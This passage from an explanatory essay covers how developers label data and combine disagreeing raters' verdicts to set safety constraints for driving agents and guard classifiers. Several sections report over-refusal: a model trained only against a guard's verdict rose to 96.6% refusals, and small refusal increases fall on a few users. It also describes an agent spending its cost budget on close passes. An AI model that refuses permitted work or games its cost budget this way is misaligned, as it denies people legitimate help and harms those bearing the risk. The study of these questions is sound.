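One alternative is to label cases near the constraint's boundary. Correcting a label there can move the boundary, whereas adding a correct label to an obviously safe case changes almost nothing. For example, Ferrao's students relabelled difficult WildGuardMix prompts, which slightly improved a classifier. However, the current model determines which cases are near the boundary, so nobody checks the label of a disguised hazard that the model classifies as safe with high confidence. People are also more likely to disagree about cases near the boundary, and when they do, an expert's label reflects a choice of standard.

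The developer can instead label the states that the current policy visits. In the earlier example of squeezing past a cyclist, a hundred steps from the cautious drivers' recordings have a 10% chance of including the manoeuvre at all, while a hundred from the trained agent's runs would include it about 30 times. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a wrong answer key in mathematics misleads a model only if the model can produce the wrong answer, and that the problem is otherwise wasted.

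In the navigation experiments by Li, Ruan and Geng, labelling a few of the agent's new runs kept the average cost within the limit on two tasks where it otherwise went over. These experiments and the one on WildGuardMix measured different things, so they don't show which use of the budget is better. The agent also has to reach a hazard before anyone can label it. That is acceptable in a simulator or for a draft answer that no user sees, but not for a car on a public road.

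For hazards that are rare and severe, neither approach may be enough. If a hazard occurs in one case in 100,000, a thousand random labels have a 1% chance of including it, but one occurrence may do more harm than all the common violations together. Experts can write or stage such cases, and the developer can exempt their labels from automatic cleaning so confident learning doesn't delete them as outliers. These cases can't be used to estimate how often a hazard occurs, and experts can only create them for hazards they think of.

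A developer can combine these approaches and still estimate the error rate if she records each case's chance of being chosen and weights the case by the inverse of that chance. Suppose an agent visits 10,000 states that the learned constraint classifies as safe, 1,000 of them near its boundary. Experts check 200 of those 1,000 and find ten hazards, each of which represents five. They also check 90 of the other 9,000 and find one hazard, which represents 100. The constraint therefore missed an estimated 150 hazards, or 1.5% of the states. Two thirds of that estimate comes from one case, so the next labels should go to states far from the boundary, where the constraint's classifications seemed most certain.

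## How should a constraint be set when raters do not agree?

Correcting labels can settle a case only if it has a right answer. When careful raters know the same facts and still disagree, someone has to choose a rule that turns their verdicts into one constraint.

### Ten raters and five clips

Suppose ten people judge five clips of a self-driving car. Three of them cycle to work, one is a driving examiner, and the other six only drive. The table shows who objects to each clip and how six rules treat it. Two rules give extra weight to some votes and forbid a clip if the objectors hold more than half the total weight. The last column keeps the share of objectors as a cost.

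| Clip | Who objects | Anyone objects | Most object | At least three object | Cyclists' votes count triple | Examiner's vote counts five times | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves round a pothole on an empty road | One driver | Forbid | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | 0.1 |
| Passes a cyclist very closely | The three cyclists | Forbid | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Allow | 0.3 |
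| Overtakes a tractor across a solid line | The examiner and three drivers | Forbid | Allow | Forbid | Allow | Forbid | 0.4 |
| Cuts across a petrol station to skip a queue | The six drivers | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Allow | Allow | 0.6 |
| Runs a red light | All ten | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | 1.0 |

The rules give the same result only for the red light. A majority vote counts every rater equally, however much each has at stake. It therefore permits the close pass, even though all the raters it would endanger object to it, and forbids the short cut, which puts hardly anyone at risk.

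A rule that forbids whatever any rater objects to protects every minority in the pool, and this may be worth many needless refusals when the harm is irreversible. But some mistaken objections remain after any clean-up of the labels. If each of ten raters independently raises a false alarm on 5% of safe cases, the rule forbids about 40% of safe cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a hundred raters it forbids 99%, so adding raters makes the constraint stricter even if nobody's standard has changed.

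Requiring three objections cuts the share of safe cases forbidden from 40% to about 1%. This rule still forbids the close pass if all three cyclists notice it. If each cyclist overlooks a tenth of such passes, all three object only 73% of the time. Requiring two objections raises this to 97%, but forbids about 9% of safe cases. No threshold helps a group with no raters in the pool. If cyclists make up 5% of the population and a company picks ten raters at random, there is a 60% chance that it picks no cyclists.

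A veto blocks fewer safe cases if only one judge has it. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI rater that scores diabetes treatment advice in the role of three judges. If the safety judge's score is at or below a cut-off, it becomes the final score. Otherwise, the final score is the average of all three. A safety judge that raises false alarms on 5% of safe cases would block about 5% of them, but that judge's standard would then apply to everyone.

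Giving experts' ratings extra weight makes most sense when raters disagree about facts. A driving examiner knows better than most people how much road a car needs to overtake a tractor, but has no special authority on how much risk a cyclist should have to accept. In the DICES chatbot data, choosing between the experts' and the crowd's ratings changes the verdict on about a third of the conversations that both groups judged.

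The graded cost keeps the most information, but it creates a problem under a budget. A budget of 25 allows an agent to run 25 red lights or make 83 close passes. If close passes save time and running red lights doesn't, the agent will use the whole budget on close passes, harming the same few people each time. The cost of 0.3 also makes a close pass look mildly harmful, although three raters consider it completely unacceptable.

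All these rules assume that raters vote independently. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six AI reviewers received the same message stating the wrong label. The average reviewer's false-alarm rate rose to 87.5%, and the majority vote's rose to 100%. Messages had much more effect when they pushed reviewers towards flagging than towards "safe". People may be less suggestible, but it is easy to collect each person's verdict before they see anyone else's.

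### Choosing the share

One way to choose the threshold is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let H be the harm from allowing something that the objectors are right about, and R the loss from forbidding something that they are wrong about. If s is the chance that they are right, forbidding is better when

$$s\,H>(1-s)\,R\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s>\frac{R}{H+R}$$

If a wrong permission and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the threshold for s is one half. Using the share of raters who object as s then amounts to a majority vote. If a wrong permission is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 10%, and two objectors out of ten are enough for a refusal.

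This argument is weakest for contested labels, because the share of people who hold a standard is not the probability that the standard is correct. The raters will probably disagree about H as well. For example, a cyclist and a driver may estimate the same probability of a collision but disagree about how bad a near miss is. Still, under the formula, a developer who uses majority vote for a severe hazard has to explain why the two mistakes should count equally.

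The rule for combining raters' judgments matters much more for a fixed limit than for a ranking. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture, used two language models to judge the responses of 12 models, one of which was also a judge. On one part of the benchmark, the judges separately found 21.4% and 23.3% of responses unsafe on average. The average was 30.9% if either judge's objection counted and 13.8% if both had to object. The safest and least safe models were the same under all four rules (each judge alone, either judge, or both). But a model with the average unsafe rate would have met a 20% limit only under the rule that both judges had to object.

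### A rule that nobody holds

Combining raters' verdicts can produce a standard that none of them would accept. Suppose one psychiatrist rejects replies that might cause harm, another rejects cold replies and a third rejects replies without a disclaimer. A majority vote forbids a reply only if at least two of them reject it, so it allows a reply that might cause harm if the reply is warm and has a disclaimer. Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists disagreed in roughly this way, call such combined labels "arithmetic compromises".

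A compromise can be an acceptable rule. Many laws contain terms that no single legislator would have written, and people accept them because they accept the procedure that produced them. But raters who label data usually haven't agreed to such a procedure, and often don't know how the developer will combine their votes.

Majority labels can also contradict each other. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that different people usually label different items, so two texts with the same disputed phrase can get opposite labels. If 40% of raters object to the phrase and three random raters judge each text, the majority objects 35% of the time, and two such texts get different labels in 46% of cases. Even if each rater is consistent, a classifier trained on the majority labels is learning from something close to random noise for these texts.

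*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, also argues on political grounds that majority votes on toxicity and safety tend to reproduce a Western, white and male perspective, because the largest group of raters outvotes the people with direct experience of the harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) provides evidence from hate-speech labels that training on majority votes makes a model overconfident about cases on which raters disagree. It tested one dataset and one type of model, and only hypothesizes that the result extends to safety classifiers. With three raters per post, a two-to-one split may also just mean that someone misread the post.

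### Predicting each rater's verdict

Davani and colleagues wait until after training to take a majority vote. Their model has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. For a new text, the model predicts every rater's label, including those of raters who would never have seen the text, and then takes the majority.

One test of predicting each rater's labels separately used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The method had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. False alarms fell, but the share of hateful posts that the model missed, judged by the majority label, rose from 31% to 40%, so the method was not clearly better for a constraint. On a second dataset, about emotions, it did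 better on two emotions and worse on four.

The separate outputs are more useful for detecting disagreement. When the 18 predicted verdicts were split, the real raters tended to be split too, and the predicted split tracked their disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence. A guard classifier could send texts with split verdicts to a person. A developer could also block a text when a third of the predicted raters object, and change that share later without retraining the model. This lower threshold might catch many of the missed posts, but Davani and colleagues tested only the majority verdict.

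*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted scores count. Five people scored each of 107,620 online comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4. From these scores, a model learns to predict how a particular rater would score a comment, using the text, the rater's identity and the groups she belongs to. The developer describes a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages each jury's predicted scores, and takes the median of the 100 averages. A comment counts as toxic if that median is 1 or more.

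The makeup of the jury can decide the result. Suppose members of a group that a comment mocks would score it 2.0 on average, and everyone else 0.6. A jury with three members of the group gives a score of 0.95, so the comment is classed as acceptable. Replacing another juror with a fourth member raises the score to 1.07, and the comment is classed as toxic. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, so developers can see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury. Developers can also vary the jury by topic, for instance by reserving seats for the people a comment is about.

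The average error in predicting an individual's score on new comments was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. Eighteen content moderators then designed juries for an imaginary platform, and 16 of the juries were usable. They contained 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool of raters, which was 74% white. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that were already divisive.

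Some of those reversals probably came from the change of model rather than the new jurors. Even when the raters came from the original pool, the jury model predicted the average score of ten raters more accurately than the ordinary classifier did. A fairer comparison would run the jury model with the original mix of raters. Nobody tested whether the people affected preferred the new decisions.

Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer can misuse the method by picking jurors who will give the desired answer, or by using the jury to avoid responsibility for a decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. Their simulated jurors also never talk to each other, so a juror with a good argument can't persuade the rest.

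### Tests on safety data

Gordon's and Davani's experiments used older models and concerned offensive comments. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with requests to an AI system. A hundred American raters each rated the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects academic studies mention most often in cases of self-harm.

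Li and colleagues gave language models the scores for 100 prompts and had them predict scores for the other 50. GPT-5's predictions for a rater were off by 19.5 points on average when it was given that rater's own scores, and by 25.6 points when it was given only the average scores of all raters. Even the smaller error is too large to place a borderline prompt reliably on one side of a cut-off.

Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, while the content of the prompts accounted for 27%. Similarly, in jury learning, information about groups alone reduced error only from 0.90 to 0.81, and most of the remaining improvement came from the individual's own labels. A jury with the right demographic mix may therefore still leave out important standards. However, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores on average,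 so giving extra weight to people who have suffered a harm would probably make a constraint stricter.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected comparable ratings of images generated from 1,000 prompts, using a demographically varied pool of raters. Developers can use such datasets to predict what different people would forbid, but they still have to decide whose objections to act on.

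### A third label

Some guard classifiers allow labels other than "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a third label, "controversial". To create it, the developers split the training data into two halves. They trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half, by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, and used both to label the other half. They labeled a text controversial when the two models disagreed. A company that uses the guard can then treat controversial texts as either safe or unsafe.

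The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for the four-billion-parameter version on four sets of prompts.

| Benchmark | No third label | Controversial treated as unsafe | Controversial treated as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

The benchmarks apply different standards, and one guard has a setting that makes it stricter or more permissive to match. Much of its advantage depends on choosing that setting well. Its largest version averages 90.0 over seven sets of prompts when the better setting is used for each. With either setting fixed, it averages about 86, no better than the older guards WildGuard and PolyGuard.

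DT-Guard's "borderline" label also comes from a model's votes. Liu and colleagues gave it to texts on which the model's three repeat judgements were split. Borderline texts make up 5.5% of the final training data. Liu and colleagues had chosen a share of about 5% in advance, so this figure doesn't measure how common disputes are.

Both labels therefore record model uncertainty, which may not match human disagreement. A model that has firmly learned one side's view of the pothole clip will give the same answer every time. Votes can also agree by chance. If a model calls a text unsafe 30% of the time, three votes will be unanimous in 37% of cases. A developer could check whether the third label marks real disputes by comparing it with the split among a large group of human raters, as in DICES or PluriHarms.

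### Writing the policy first

Another approach replaces raters' votes on individual cases with a written list of categories. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of harmful and harmless categories, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and each text gets its label from its category. Further steps translate the texts, rephrase them and rewrite them as attacks, and a classifier is trained on the results.

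Sharma and colleagues consider the harmless list essential for limiting needless refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0*, the guard whose developers overturned many benchmark labels, applies the idea on a larger scale. It has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, and for every harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless prompts on the same topic with similar words but a different purpose.

A written policy settles many disputes. The two raters who disagreed about potholes can both apply the rule "cross the line only to avoid a collision", even if one of them thinks it too strict. The rule can also be made public, and people can argue about 46 policies far more easily than a million labels. When the policy changes, the developer can generate new labels without hiring the raters again.

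Oesterling and colleagues point out that the drafters still have to choose between standards. Different drafters reach different policies. Qwen3Guard's developers suggest that some benchmarks allow a doubtful prompt because the model may answer it safely, while others block it at the start.

Some of the disagreement is settled by the model that generates the examples. Suppose a student asks how to purify a solid by dissolving it and letting it crystallise. This is school chemistry, but the technique might also purify a restricted chemical. If the policy doesn't cover this case, the model's choice of examples will determine where the boundary falls, and no rater will have recorded an objection. The developer can look for such gaps by having several people apply the draft policy to difficult cases before generating any data.

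Changing the text of a policy may also have little effect on a guard that has already learned another one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave several models an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most general models followed it, even when that meant marking dangerous prompts as safe. The specialised guards Llama Guard and Nemotron were much worse at following it. This resistance to new definitions might be useful against an attacker, but a company that adopts a new policy will probably need to retrain such guards.

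### Who has to live with the line?

The best argument for a single threshold is that the system must eventually act one way or the other. A car either leaves its lane or stays in it, and a guard either blocks a prompt or lets it through. People also need to know in advance what the system will do. The argument is strongest when the harm falls on someone who didn't choose the system. For example, a passenger who accepts passing cyclists closely shouldn't be able to choose a setting that makes the car do so.

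The case for a single limit is weaker when the risk falls mainly on the user. A hospital, a school and a crime writer could reasonably want different limits on descriptions of injuries, and a guard with strict and lenient settings can provide them. But a prevention researcher and a person in danger might both ask which objects appear in studies of self-harm, and any rule will treat them alike if the system knows nothing else about them.

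Caution also harms people, though the people it harms are rarely among those who object. Qwen3Guard's developers trained a small language model with a reward that depended only on whether Qwen3Guard judged the model's output safe, counting controversial output as unsafe. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% of test prompts, though many were justified because most of the prompts were harmful. When the developers also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the model refused only 5.3% of prompts, and a separate judge rated 86.5% of its responses safe, up from 47.5% before training. The same judge rated 99.7% safe under the first reward, so making the model more helpful also made it somewhat less safe.

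A small average increase in refusals can fall heavily on a few people. Sharma and colleagues report that an improved version of their classifiers raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. If chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and received all the extra refusals, 38% of them would be blocked as a result. To weigh that burden, a developer can ask raters whether allowing each case would harm someone and whether refusing it would, and can include people who need the answer among the raters. If the developer keeps each rater's verdicts as well as the combined label, it can later change the rule for combining them without collecting the labels again.
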